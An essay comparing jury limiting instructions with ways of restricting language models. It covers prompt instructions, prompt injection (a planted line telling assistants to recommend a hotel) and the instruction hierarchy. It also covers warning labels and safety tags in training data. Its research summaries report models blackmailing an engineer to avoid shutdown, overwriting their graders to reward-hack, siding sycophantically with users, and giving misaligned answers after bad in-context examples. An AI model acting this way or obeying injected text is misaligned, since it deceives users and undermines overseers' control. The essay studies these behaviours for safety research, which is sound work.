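Courts can sometimes avoid this loss by dividing a trial. When one defendant's confession names another, as in *Bruton*, a court can try them separately so that only the confessing defendant's jury hears it. But witnesses may then have to testify twice, and the two juries may reach inconsistent verdicts. Courts can also hold one trial in two stages. If a defendant is accused of possessing a gun despite a felony conviction, the jury can first decide whether he had the gun and only then hear about the conviction.

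A stipulation gives jurors the fact they need without the details that might prejudice them. In *Old Chief v. United States* (1997), the defendant was charged with assault with a dangerous weapon, using a gun in a violent crime, and possessing a gun as a felon. The last charge required the prosecution to prove that he had a felony conviction, and it wanted to show that the conviction was for a violent assault. The Supreme Court held that the jury should learn only that the conviction existed.

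Cicchini and White's experiment gives this approach some support, since jurors who read a stipulation convicted less often than those who read about the earlier conviction and were given a limiting instruction.

Judges can also redact a conviction by telling jurors that it exists but not what it was for. *Evidence Law's Blind Spots* (Macleod, 2023) reports that some states require this when prosecutors use a conviction to attack a defendant's testimony. Redaction makes the permitted use harder, because jurors can't tell whether the old crime involved dishonesty. Virginia's rule partly addresses this by letting jurors hear when a conviction was for perjury.

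### What jurors imagine instead

Excluding evidence works as intended only if jurors don't guess at what is missing, but real juries in Arizona did guess about insurance. *Jury Room Ruminations on Forbidden Topics* (2001), which also draws on videotaped Arizona juries, criticises the assumption that jurors will ignore a topic that nobody raises in court. Heidi Liu's research, which Macleod cites, found that jurors who hear nothing about liability insurance often assume the defendant has it.

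Macleod tested whether race affects these guesses in preregistered experiments with 1,131 participants. They read a short account, based on *Old Chief*, of a man who denied firing a gun during a street fight. Half read that his name was DeShawn Washington, and half that it was Dylan Anderson. In a pretest, people took DeShawn Washington to be Black and Dylan Anderson to be white. Participants rated how likely the man was to be guilty, from 0 (certainly innocent) to 10 (certainly guilty).

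| What jurors knew about the defendant's past | DeShawn Washington | Dylan Anderson | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6.06 | 5.87 | 0.19 |
| A felony conviction for an unnamed crime | 7.10 | 6.64 | 0.46 |
| A conviction for violent assault | 7.12 | 7.15 | −0.03 |
| A conviction for falsifying business records | 5.83 | 5.41 | 0.42 |

When jurors didn't know what the conviction was for, they rated Washington significantly more likely to be guilty than Anderson. The gap disappeared when they learned that the conviction was for a violent assault. In the experiment that asked for ratings before and after this disclosure, Anderson's rating rose by 0.54 and Washington's by 0.11. Jurors had apparently already assumed something violent about Washington.

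Redaction therefore protected Anderson more than Washington. If we count full disclosure of the assault as unrestricted exposure, the redacted conviction's remaining influence is 0.60 for Anderson and 0.98 for Washington, which means that hiding the nature of the crime removed about 40% of the conviction's effect for Anderson and 2% for Washington.

These ratios compare ratings from two experiments, and the jurors who heard about the unnamed crime also knew of an extra charge of possessing a gun as a felon. The evidence that redaction is worse than silence is also statistically weak. The racial gap was significant when jurors heard about an unnamed conviction (0.46) and not significant when they knew of no conviction (0.19), but the difference between those two gaps was not significant. The rise in Anderson's rating is better evidence of biased guessing, though the names may also have suggested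 different incomes or neighbourhoods.

Macleod took the idea from research on employment. Some American laws forbid employers from asking job applicants about criminal records, partly to help Black applicants, who are more likely to have a record. Several studies found that employers discriminated more against young Black men after these laws took effect, apparently using race as a substitute for the missing information.

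Jurors may also guess about a defendant's record when they are told nothing about it. For both men, jurors who first heard nothing about the defendant's past lowered their ratings when they learned of the business-records conviction, probably because they had allowed for something worse. Macleod proposes barring prosecutors from introducing convictions while leaving defendants free to reveal their own, so that someone with a minor record can correct the jury's assumptions.

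### Which remedies have the best support

Exclusion before trial has the strongest support, because evidence that jurors never hear can't influence them directly. It is imperfect because jurors guess at what they haven't heard, but nothing in Macleod's results suggests that their guesses do as much harm as hearing about a violent conviction. When jurors need one fact from the evidence, a stipulation is the best substitute. Its support comes mainly from a single experiment, and *Old Chief* shows the risk of stipulating to a conviction without details, which jurors can imagine for themselves.

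Once jurors have heard the evidence, the best-supported remedy is to tell them that it is unreliable, if that is true. The support comes from several experiments and the meta-analysis by Steblay and colleagues. Deliberation has the next-best support, as more than one team has found that it helps jurors disregard evidence. But Hans and Doob's result is a reason not to rely on it when jurors may use a criminal record for only one purpose.

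Suspicion worked in two studies by the same team, but on its own it had no detectable effect in the experiment by Sandberg and colleagues. Their four-part package has even weaker support. Depending on the experiment, legal explanations have helped, made no difference or backfired, so a judge can't count on them, especially when the evidence is a criminal record. McCowan's moral wording has the least support, since it failed in two fairly large experiments.

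## Telling a model in the prompt how to treat what it reads

A developer can put material in a language model's prompt along with a restriction on how to use it, much as a judge instructs a jury. Neither the material nor the restriction changes the model's weights.

If a prompt contains "hot: cold", "tall: short" and then "early:", a model will probably continue with "late", although nobody has asked for opposites. Picking up a pattern from examples in the prompt is called in-context learning. The pattern isn't always the one the user intended. In *In-Context Learning (and Unlearning) of Length Biases*, Schoch and Ji (2025) found that models also learn from something as incidental as the length of the examples.

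### Bad examples in the prompt

Afonin, Andriianov and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning*, tested whether bad examples in a prompt can cause emergent misalignment, as they can in fine-tuning. They showed 11 models 16 questions with bad answers, all on one subject, which was medicine, personal finance or extreme sports. One answer recommended cryptocurrency instead of a savings account for a child's education. The researchers then asked up to 48 open-ended questions, leaving out any on the same subject as the examples. GPT-4o graded the replies, and a coherent reply counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 out of 100 for alignment with human values.

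Without the examples, the models gave no misaligned answers, apart from one unfriendly reply by Gemini 3 Pro about keeping a neighbour off a lawn. With the examples, Gemini 3 Pro gave misaligned answers 21.4% of the time. The rate was 10% to 13% for three other Gemini models, 6.4% for two Grok models, and below 2% for the Kimi and Qwen models, including two that gave no misaligned answers.

The examples don't have to be dangerous. When the researchers used common false beliefs, such as the idea that you can curse people if you know their true names, Gemini 3 Pro's rate was 24.2%. After only two false statements, Kimi K2 Thinking's answer to a user was that the only cure for a hangover was more alcohol. But when a quarter of the examples were false, the rates in four models fell to between 0.4% and 1.6%. Most real prompts are presumably closer to that mixture.

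Larger models did worse than smaller ones in five of nine comparisons and better in only one. Letting a model reason before it answered didn't help either. All 11 models date from 2025, so these rates may not hold for later models.

Afonin and colleagues saw no misalignment, however, when they put 64 examples of insecure code into the prompts of four models. Betley and colleagues had found none in GPT-4o with up to 256 examples, even though fine-tuning that model on such code did make it misaligned. Afonin and colleagues suspect that the code looked too unlike the ordinary questions that followed it. Qwen3 Max answered the hangover question with computer code.

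### Safety against the pattern

Afonin and colleagues think two things that models learn in training conflict here, giving safe answers and fitting their answers to the context. Usually one answer does both, but after 16 bad answers a safe reply breaks the pattern.

To test this, the researchers used the false beliefs again and began the prompt with an instruction to prioritise either safety or adhering to the context.

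| Model | Misaligned answers, no instruction | Told to put safety first | Told to follow the context | Remaining influence under the safety instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 24.2% | 1.2% | 41.2% | 0.05 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 3.8% | 0% | 7.5% | 0 |
| Grok 4 | 7.7% | 4.1% | 7.3% | 0.53 |
| Qwen3 Next 80B Thinking | 3.4% | 0% | 15.1% | 0 |

The safety instruction removed nearly all the effect in three models and about half in Grok 4. Most instructions to jurors work less well than that. The context instruction raised the rate in every model except Grok 4.

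These results fit the theory but test it only weakly. Almost any model that follows instructions will give safer answers when told to put safety first. When the context consists entirely of wrong answers, telling a model to follow it is close to asking for another wrong answer. The rise could simply come from the model following the instruction, whether or not there was any conflict before.

The models' written reasoning is better evidence. Harm, danger or recklessness came up in 67% of the reasoning behind misaligned answers, which counts against the rival explanation that the examples change what a model treats as harmful. When a beginner asked Gemini 3 Pro about trying out scuba equipment in the ocean, it reasoned that safety warnings would break the pattern, and answered that nothing bad would happen. In another run on the same question, it reasoned in favor of safety and listed burst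 lungs and drowning as risks. This looks like a conflict between following the pattern and answering safely, which can go either way. However, written reasoning doesn't always reflect what produced an answer, and the researchers examined only 264 examples.

In the first diving answer, the model also reasoned that the user was testing whether it would endorse misinformation. Some of these answers may therefore be closer to playing along with a game than to general misalignment, though the diving answer would be just as dangerous to someone who really planned to dive the next day.

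The safety instruction works more like an instruction to disregard the examples than one that limits how the model uses them. Afonin and colleagues did not measure whether the models could still use the examples for a permitted task, such as explaining what was wrong with the advice.

### Reading a document without obeying it

Models face a more ordinary version of the problem whenever they read a web page. Suppose a user asks for a summary of some hotel reviews, and the page contains a line telling AI assistants to recommend one particular hotel. The assistant may use that line as information, for instance to warn the user, but must not obey it. Security researchers call this attack prompt injection. It can work because the model receives the user's request and the web page as one long sequence of tokens, and has to have learned which parts to take instructions from.

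Developers deal with this by ranking instructions by source. *Prompt Governance?* (2026) describes the "chain of command" in OpenAI's Model Spec, the published rules for how its models should behave. OpenAI's rules come first, then the application developer's, then the user's, while a web page has no authority of its own.

*Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) divides the model's job into three steps. The model has to find the instructions in what it reads, work out which ones apply, and write a reply that follows only those. The middle step amounts to a subtraction:

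instructions that apply = all instructions − those that conflict with a higher-ranked one

An instruction also counts as conflicting if it goes beyond what a higher-ranked source has authorised. The user asked for a summary, not a recommendation, so the model should ignore the line about the hotel even though nobody forbade it.

Models learn the ranking in training, and *IH-Benchmark* (2026) lists several methods. One attaches a signal to each token showing what kind of source it came from, so that the model can distinguish words in a user's message from the same words on a web page. Another trains models to ignore instructions embedded in documents. A third uses reinforcement learning, in which the model tries a task and training makes successful replies more likely. *IH-Challenge* (2026) provides tasks for training the most capable models this way. In one task, the model holds a secret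 code, and lower-ranked text is written to make it reveal the code.

A model can practise on thousands of conflicts and have every mistake corrected, whereas most jurors hear a limiting instruction only a few times in their lives and never learn whether they followed it. But practising changes the model's weights, so how well a restriction in the prompt works depends on that earlier training.

A ranking also covers only whose orders to follow, not whose claims to believe, so it doesn't apply to a false statement on a web page that gives no orders. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) reviews several 2026 experiments on this problem. In one, AI agents adopted corrupted results from their software tools more than a third of the time, whichever tool it was, and rarely warned the user. In another, models checking code for security holes missed more of them after a false assurance that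 the code was fine, and instructions in the prompt did not reliably fix this. But when researchers gave models a wrong answer key for grading, the models often ignored it.

### Language models as mock jurors

Several teams have used language models as mock jurors, mostly to test whether they could stand in for human participants. In *Large language models (LLMs) as jurors* (2025), Sun, Zappala and colleagues repeated a mock-jury experiment on sexual assault with three models from 2024, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. The models rated the defendant's probability of guilt slightly higher than people had (63.6 against 58.8 out of 100) but voted guilty much less often (21% against 49%). Whether the models seem harsher or more lenient than people therefore depends on whether a researcher collects ratings or verdicts.

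Harrington and Stillwell (2026), in *Michael Scott Is Not a Juror*, used the facts of *Bruton*. About 1,200 Americans eligible for jury service each read one of four versions of George's confession. One named the other defendant, William, one replaced his name with a blank, one replaced it with "the other person", and one incriminated him only in combination with his own testimony. Participants rated from 0 to 10 how much more likely the confession made them to find William guilty. The researchers then gave three 2025 models (GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5) each participant's sex, ethnicity, politics, income and education, and asked for that person's rating.

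| | Average error | Average lean |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 2.52 | −0.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 2.93 | +0.81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.36 | −2.34 |

Harrington and Stillwell conclude that all three models did worse than people, whose ratings were 2.03 points from the human average. The comparison is unfair to the models because it measures people against their average but models against individuals, who are harder to predict. If the ratings were roughly bell-shaped, two randomly chosen participants would differ by about 2.9 points, so GPT-4.1 predicted people somewhat better than another participant's rating would have. Claude's error is more serious because Claude rated the confession more than two points too low on average.

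Letting the models invent their own jurors had gone worse. One juror was a 102-year-old marine biologist and DJ, and another was Michael Scott, the manager in the television comedy *The Office*.

Neither the people nor the models received a limiting instruction. Both had to say how far George's words counted against William, which is what the judge in *Bruton* told jurors not to consider. The experiment measures how incriminating each wording is, so it can't show whether a model would follow a limiting instruction.

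*Judge AI* (2026) comes a little closer. It gave GPT-4o an appeal that researchers had earlier given to real judges, varying how sympathetic the defendant was. Sympathy is legally irrelevant, but it influenced the judges and not GPT-4o, which decided more like the law students in a follow-up experiment. Perhaps some facts that sway judges have little effect on a model anyway. An instruction to ignore them would then appear to work without having done anything.

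No one seems to have published a direct test in which a model reads inadmissible evidence and a judge then tells it to disregard that evidence. Such a test would be easy to run, because the cases that Wistrich and colleagues gave to judges are short written descriptions that a researcher could give to a model almost unchanged. The details should preferably be new, since the originals were published in 2005 and may be in the training data.

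### Telling a model to ignore a score or a label

The nearest substitutes come from office work. Companies often use one model to grade another's output, and the prompt may still contain a grade from an earlier round. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to score 20 texts from 0 to 5. One version of the prompt included a supposed earlier score, which was a random number below 4. Seven of the eight models gave lower scores on average when they saw it, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's average fell the most, by 0.7 points. Lowering their scores wasn't unreasonable in itself, because the prompt presented the number as a genuine evaluation.

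The researchers then told GPT-4.1 to disregard earlier scores, using one of the texts.

| Average score from GPT-4.1 | No earlier score in the prompt | Earlier score in the prompt | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 4.25 | 3.82 | −0.43 |
| Warning to disregard it | 4.50 | 4.04 | −0.46 |

The remaining influence of the earlier score is 1.07 when measured against a warned model that saw no earlier score, so the warning removed none of it. The calculation used for the jury experiments gives 0.47, which suggests that the warning removed about half of the effect, but it doesn't account for the warning also raising the score when there was nothing to disregard.

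The standard jury experiment has no group that is told to ignore something it never heard, because a judge couldn't sensibly give that instruction. Some of the apparent benefit of instructions might therefore come from making jurors more cautious about convicting in general.

The same one-sentence warning, which had failed completely on the other task, nearly succeeded when the same model, GPT-4.1, sorted business messages by whether they complied with the rules. Without the warning, a wrong label in the prompt cut accuracy from 76.3% to 68.5%. With the warning, accuracy was 74.4% whether or not the label was there, though a few answers still switched to the wrong label.

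Newer models still have this problem. *Does the Outfit Change the Price?* (2026) asked four models to value the same cheap necklace in different photographs. Claude Fable 5 valued it 3.3 times as highly in a formal photograph as in one taken in a yard. With an instruction meant to remove the bias, the ratio was 2.6. GPT-5.6, Grok 4.5 and Kimi K3 showed no reliable improvement, but the experiment collected ten or fewer answers per version, so it could easily have missed a small one.

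### Asking a copy that never saw it

A researcher can find out how a model would have answered without a piece of information by deleting it from the prompt and asking again, which is impossible with a juror who has already heard the evidence. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, ran this test on GPT-4.1 and a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B. They wrote 65 yes-or-no decisions about a person, such as whether to approve a loan, and varied the person's race and gender. They compared each answer with the same model's answer when the prompt mentioned neither.

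Telling the models to ignore race and gender reduced some of the differences between groups, but it moved individual answers further from the "blind" answers the models gave when they weren't shown race or gender. GPT-4.1's average distance from its blind answer, measured in log-odds of saying yes, rose from 3.85 to 4.64. When asked what it would have decided had it not known race and gender, the distance rose to 9.24. Part of the increase came from the instructions making the models more likely to say yes to everyone, which a test that looked only for differences between groups would have missed.

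The researchers also gave the models 60 disputes between two people and varied which of them was the user. GPT-4.1 leaned towards the user by 9.34 points on a log-odds scale. When it was told not to be biased towards the user, it leaned towards the other person by 5.94 points. The remaining influence is −0.64, a much clearer case of overcorrection than any in the jury experiments.

The most effective method was to let the model put the question to a fresh copy of itself that had never seen the forbidden facts. When the researchers supplied the copy's answer, both models mostly adopted it, and the bias for or against particular groups was no longer detectable. This resembles excluding evidence before trial, except that it can be done after the model has read the evidence. But the models rarely consulted a copy on their own. GPT-4.1 did so in only 24% of cases when told to ignore race and gender,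 and Qwen sometimes gave the copy the facts it was supposed to leave out.

In the disputes, GPT-4.1 accepted the copy's answer 83% of the time when that answer favoured the user and 76% of the time when it didn't. Christian and Mazor take this as a sign that the model was sometimes knowingly siding with the user, since it could see an unbiased answer and didn't have to imagine one. But a model that has read the whole prompt may also give more weight to its own biased first judgment, as a juror might, without knowingly siding with the user.

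## Putting warnings and labels in the training text

A restriction in a prompt lasts only as long as the conversation. Developers who want it to last longer can write it into the training text, next to the material it applies to. The simplest version keeps a bad example and adds a note saying it is bad.

Researchers hoped for something like this before chatbots became popular. *The Pile* (2021) introduced an 800-gigabyte collection of text for training language models, and argued against cleaning up such collections to prevent undesirable output. A person who reads something racist doesn't immediately adopt its views. The paper argued that models should likewise be able to understand undesirable content "and then decide to ignore it", and that understanding it would also help them learn what not to do.

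### Why a warning can fail

Suppose a training document contains a request for a login page, then the comment "DO NOT USE", then insecure code. Training makes the warning more probable after the request, and the code more probable after the warning. When somebody later asks for a login page, the probability that the model writes both is

p(warning and code | request) = p(warning | request) × p(code | request, warning)

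and training has raised both factors. If each is 90%, the model writes a warning followed by insecure code 81% of the time. A programmer takes "DO NOT USE" as a reason to write something else, but the loss doesn't reward the model for taking it that way. (Loss masking, which gives the model no training signal to produce the code, would avoid this.) The model might still learn the programmer's reading from other documents, in which people act on warnings, so the formula can't settle what will happen.

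Enkhbayar (2025), in *Learning from Negative Examples*, tested the effect of warnings in training text on Llama-3.2-3B, an open model with about 3 billion weights. Enkhbayar trained some copies of the model on vulnerable code presented as correct, and others on vulnerable code labelled with notes such as "DO NOT USE" and "INSECURE", in passages explaining what to avoid. Other versions of the data described vulnerabilities in prose without any code, or only mentioned them in fiction and news reports. Enkhbayar mixed each version with clean code, then asked the models for database queries, file operations and login code.

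| Training text | Outputs with vulnerable code | Remaining influence |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 16.7% | 0 |
| Vulnerable code presented as correct | 83.3% | 1 |
| Vulnerable code with warnings | 76.7% | 0.90 |
| Prose descriptions without code | 33.3% | 0.25 |
| Indirect mentions | 23.3% | 0.10 |
| Secure code only | 10.0% | −0.10 |

The warnings removed only about a tenth of the effect. Every output from the warning-trained model contained the warning, as expected from the multiplication above. A customer would at least see a notice above the insecure code, but the notice wouldn't help them tell which code was insecure, because the model also put it on the 23% of outputs that had no vulnerable code.

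All the rates in the table are multiples of one thirtieth, which suggests about 30 outputs per model. If so, the gap between 83.3% and 76.7% is two outputs, and the true benefit of the warnings could be as large as about 25 points. The experiment therefore can't rule out that the warnings helped, but it does show that they did far too little, since the rise from 16.7% to 76.7% is much too large to be chance. The smaller rise after prose descriptions, from perhaps five outputs to ten, could be chance.

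This study also has a single author, and it tested only small models, and only on code. A larger model might make better use of a warning. Enkhbayar measured what the models wrote but not whether they had become better at spotting insecure code, so the warned examples may have served the permitted purpose well.

To find out why the warnings failed, Enkhbayar used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of separate features. In another small model, Gemma-2-2B, a feature associated with running code was seven to nine times as active during vulnerable code as during safe code, with or without a warning. Enkhbayar concludes that the model doesn't distinguish describing a vulnerability from producing one. But the model was producing vulnerable code in both cases, so similar activity is to be expected. A better test would compare the feature's activity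 when the model writes vulnerable code with its activity when the model criticises that code.

In the repair experiment, switching off four suspect features while the model wrote its answers left the rate of vulnerable code at 88%. Fine-tuning the model with those features switched off cut the rate to 0%, with a modest loss of general coding ability. The starting rates in these follow-up tests don't match those in the main experiment (one test of prompts began at 7%), so it is hard to say how much the method repaired. The method also requires access to the model's internals and a good guess about which features to switch off.

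Training a model not to write a piece of text can still teach it some of that text. In *Large Language Models Sometimes Generate Purely Negatively-Reinforced Text*, Roger (2023) trained a very small model, Pythia-160M, with certain passwords appearing only in examples that penalized it for writing them. The model guessed those passwords 13% more often than chance. The effect is small, and Roger built the setup to show that this could happen, but a warning label is a much weaker signal than a penalty.

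### Describing bad behaviour without showing it

In Enkhbayar's experiment, it was safer to leave out the example and keep only a description. However, descriptions can also change a model's behaviour when they are about the model itself.

In 2025, Hu, Wright and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic studied reward hacking, which means earning a high score on a task in a way that defeats its purpose. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, they generated two sets of documents about Anthropic's model, Claude. One set described Claude as always reward hacking when it gets the chance, and the other described it as never doing so. Both sets discussed reward hacking at length, but neither contained an example of it.

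The researchers trained several pretrained models on one set or the other and gave them tasks that invited a little cheating, such as writing a phone review that should sound as positive as possible. In the largest model of one series, the rate of reward hacking was 4.7% before this training, 9.1% after the first set and 3.5% after the second. In a Haiku model, one of Anthropic's smaller models, the rates were 4.1%, 7.2% and 2.9%. But one model showed no increase after the first set, and another showed no decrease after the second.

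The team also tested a more serious kind of cheating, in which the model could overwrite the code that graded it. The Haiku model tried this 0.09% of the time after training on documents saying that Claude always cheats, compared with 0.02% without them. Realistic post-training, the final stage that shapes a model into an assistant, removed that increase and left only weaker effects on ordinary reward hacking. Hu and colleagues call the work preliminary, and they used far more text on the subject, in one block, than training data would normally contain.

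These documents stated as fact that Claude cheats, rather than warning against cheating, and the model trained on them would later answer as Claude. A document saying that cheating is wrong and that Claude avoids it would be closer to the second set, which reduced cheating.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) asked in *Alignment Pretraining* whether the same thing happens with everything people write about dangerous AI. They pretrained four models, each with 6.9 billion weights, and changed only the text about AI. They gave the models thousands of scenarios with two possible actions. In one scenario, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own. The documents about AI that the researchers added made up about 1% of the training text and covered some of the scenarios but not others.

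| Training text | Misaligned choices, scenarios the documents covered | Misaligned choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary web text plus documents about misbehaving AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary web text plus documents about well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

The evidence that stories about misaligned AI make models misaligned is weaker than the paper's title suggests. A model guessing at random would choose the misaligned action half the time, so 45% and 51% are both close to chance. The increase appeared only in scenarios that the documents had covered. After post-training, the model trained on the extra stories made fewer misaligned choices than the model trained on ordinary text.

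The fall to 9% is much harder to dismiss, and it carried over to scenarios that the documents hadn't covered. If we take the model trained on little text about AI as N and the ordinary model as E, the remaining influence is −1.57 for the covered scenarios, so the good documents more than cancelled the effect of the bad ones, which were all still in the training text. Many of the good documents also mention the bad behaviour, because they describe an AI that considers a misaligned action and then decides against it.

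The benefit mostly survived post-training. When prompted to give helpful, honest and harmless answers, the model trained on the good documents made misaligned choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. But the good documents did not reliably protect against emergent misalignment when Tice and colleagues later fine-tuned on narrowly harmful data. They also trained each model only once, and their test had models choose between two written options, which is very different from acting.

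### Labels that developers can use later

A model trained on text with plain warnings writes the warning itself and then produces the text that usually follows it. Developers can avoid this by choosing the label themselves each time the model is used.

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, did this with control tokens, special symbols that developers add to text to steer a model. A classifier scored every sentence in the training data for toxicity, and the researchers put a "good" or "bad" token in front of it accordingly. The model learned two sets of probabilities:

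p(next words | good token) and p(next words | bad token)

The model could learn grammar and facts from toxic sentences while associating their toxicity with the bad token. When the researchers began the generated text with the good token, the average toxicity score fell from 0.0141 to 0.0011, a drop of about 92%. For a given reduction in toxicity, the method preserved more general ability than deleting toxic documents or training the model to give toxic words a low probability.

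Those models had only 124 million weights, which was very small even for 2023. The same classifier labelled the training data and graded the results, so the models could have learned to avoid what the classifier detects rather than toxicity in general. Korbak and colleagues also found that labelling text from the start of pretraining worked better than adding the labels during fine-tuning, and later teams have built on this.

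In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) used a tag for harmful text differently. They inserted it at random points in harmful passages and never in safe ones. When the model later writes, the software keeps several possible continuations and checks how probable the tag would be as the next token in each. It drops the half where the tag is most probable and chooses among the rest. The model's learned ability to recognise harmful text thus limits what it writes, even though the tag never appears in the answer.

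The researchers rewrote harmful passages as well as tagging them. One original was a web page that presented a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, as one more item in a gallery. In the rewritten version, a child asks about the postcard and a parent explains what lynching was and why people did it. The researchers turned the most harmful passages into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a request, and then into short educational articles about why the request was harmful.

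The table shows how often models with 1.7 billion weights complied with harmful requests. All had received safety training and at first refused almost every such request. Maini and colleagues then fine-tuned them on harmless maths problems, which often erodes safety training.

| Pretraining text | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|
| Raw web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text | 43.8% |
| Safest text and rewritten passages | 33.6% |
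| The same, with refusal dialogues | 25.1% |
| The same, with educational articles | 20.0% |
| The same, with tags that steer the output | about 8% |

A model that learned only during fine-tuning to link the tag with harmful text answered about 30% of the requests. That model seems to have had ordinary pretraining, without the rewritten passages or the refusals, so the timing of the tags probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

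Removing harmful text made the model *more* likely to answer harmful requests, perhaps because it had never learned to recognise them. Yet Tice and colleagues found that removing text about AI reduced misaligned choices. Both results can be right because the tests differ. To refuse a request for a weapon, a model has to recognise what the request is for, but it can choose the honest of two options without having read about dishonest AIs.

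### Facts that rewriting can't remove

Rewriting a text changes how it presents a fact but does not remove a fact that is dangerous in itself. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Beyond Safe Data* with an artificial world of drugs and their effects. There, a model is allowed to tell users that drug B leads to heart failure, since a patient might need to know, but it must not answer a user who asks what would cause heart failure in somebody else. The same fact supports both the permitted use and the forbidden one, as an old conviction does in court.

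The researchers trained small models on different versions of the text and then attacked them, either by supplying the first word of the model's reply or by fine-tuning on harmless data. When they deleted the statements that ran from a harmful effect back to its cause, the attacks still worked 30.6% and 43.2% of the time. The models had apparently inferred the deleted statements from those that ran from cause to effect. When the researchers instead rewrote the effect-to-cause statements to describe the effect as dangerous, the attacks worked more often, 43.0% and 62.0% of the time. Deleting every mention of a harmful effect stopped nearly all the attacks but lowered accuracy on safe questions from 73.5% to 53.9%.

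This fits Enkhbayar's result better than it fits the success of rewriting in *Safety Pretraining*. A conversation about lynching can teach a model to discuss the subject with care while explaining little that would help someone do harm. In the drug world, a single sentence contains everything an attacker needs, with or without a warning.

### Teaching the model to judge what it has just written

Li and colleagues proposed a different kind of label. They split the training text into segments of about a hundred words and used a small safety classifier to add a verdict after each one, either "Safe" or "Unsafe" with a category such as violence. They put an end-of-text symbol after each unsafe verdict, so the model learns to check its own writing at regular intervals and stop when the verdict is unsafe. They repeated the format in post-training so that the model would keep doing this as an assistant.

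In the drug world, adding verdicts to the filtered text cut the attacks' success rates to 7.6% and 2.2%, while accuracy on safe questions was 75.0%. The method also made attacks less successful when the researchers tried it on real web text with models of 1.7 billion weights. They also measured how well models recognize unsafe replies, which most of these experiments leave out. A model that saw verdicts throughout training caught 91.2% of unsafe replies, compared with 80.4% for one that saw them only in post-training, though the first model raised slightly more false alarms.

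In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) replaced the one-word verdict with a short reflection. They wrote a constitution, a list of values that the finished assistant should have, and had another model use it to comment on passages from the training data. The comments are in the first person, average 53 tokens and appear in about 10% of documents. Half of the annotated text is harmful.

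The researchers compared including reflections throughout pretraining with including them only in midtraining, the stage between general pretraining and post-training. In their larger models, with 3 billion weights, early reflections reduced risky choices in moral dilemmas by about 19 percentage points compared with late ones, and by about 18 compared with none. In models with 1.7 billion weights and less training text, the corresponding reductions were only 4 and 2 points. The larger effect in the larger models is encouraging for anyone hoping to use the method on much larger ones, but two sizes aren't enough to establish a trend.

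The reflections helped in the dilemmas only if the post-training examples expressed the same values in the same style. When post-training used ordinary assistant replies, the early advantage in the dilemmas did not appear. Minder and colleagues explain this by saying that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many characters, and post-training has to attach the assistant to the right one.

Early labels aren't best for every purpose. In the same experiments, late reflections protected against jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals) at least as well as early ones. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) varied when the methods from *Safety Pretraining* began. Under ordinary text generation, the safest models before any fine-tuning were those trained on only safe text for the first 20% or 60% of pretraining,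 before the rewritten passages, refusals and tags were introduced. When the software used the tags to steer the output, using the methods from the start of pretraining worked best. Models trained on only safe text throughout were again the least safe.

### Explaining good conduct

The methods above try to make bad text harmless or useful. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) worked mainly with text showing good conduct, and studied which kinds of text have effects that carry over to new situations. Anthropic had found that Claude models sometimes behaved badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down.

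The researchers first tried to reduce misaligned behaviour in Claude Sonnet 4 by training it on near-copies of the test. They generated tens of thousands of similar dilemmas and trained on about 10,000 transcripts in which the model did the right thing. This lowered the rate only from 22% to 15%. Training on transcripts in which the model also discussed its ethical reasons for acting well lowered it to about 3%, and tripling the amount of this text lowered it to about 1%.

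A very different dataset, in which a *user* faces a dilemma and the model gives thoughtful advice, did just as well with one twenty-eighth of the text. The model trained on it also did better on a broader automated behaviour check than models trained on the near-copies. The quality of the answers mattered a great deal. When Kutasov and colleagues left out the step in which Claude revised each answer to match its constitution, misaligned behaviour was 19%.

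In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, though few of these texts resembled the blackmail test. The improvements lasted through later reinforcement learning. But the tests cover a limited set of fictional situations, and the researchers say they don't fully understand why some kinds of text work better than others.

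### Which labels help

Adding reasons to a label like "DO NOT USE" may not be enough, because Enkhbayar's warned examples also came with explanations of what to avoid. The important difference is probably what the model practises writing after the explanation. In Enkhbayar's data it is insecure code, whereas in the advice that Kutasov and colleagues used, and in the stories about well-behaved AIs, the reasoning leads to a good decision. A text can mention a bad option in some detail if it goes on to reject it.

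When the training text contains the bad behaviour itself, a label helps if something later acts on it. An unsafe verdict ends the reply, and the developer's software can always supply the good token or steer away from the harm tag. Enkhbayar's model wrote its warning and then went on to write the code because nothing in its training or software made it stop.

A label must also reliably distinguish good text from bad. Li and colleagues point out that *Safety Pretraining* placed its tags at random, so a tag could come before the harmful words it referred to, and the model didn't learn to judge what it had just read. They think this is why those tags depend so heavily on special software. Minder and colleagues found that reflections on both harmful and harmless documents worked better than reflections on only one kind.

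They also tried third-person reflections and plain summaries of the documents. In their smaller models, neither improved much on ordinary pretraining in a test of the constitution's values. Perhaps the model learns what "I" would think from a first-person comment, but treats a third-person note as more text about the world. But the post-training examples also used first-person reflections, so the other formats may have done poorly only because they didn't match those examples.

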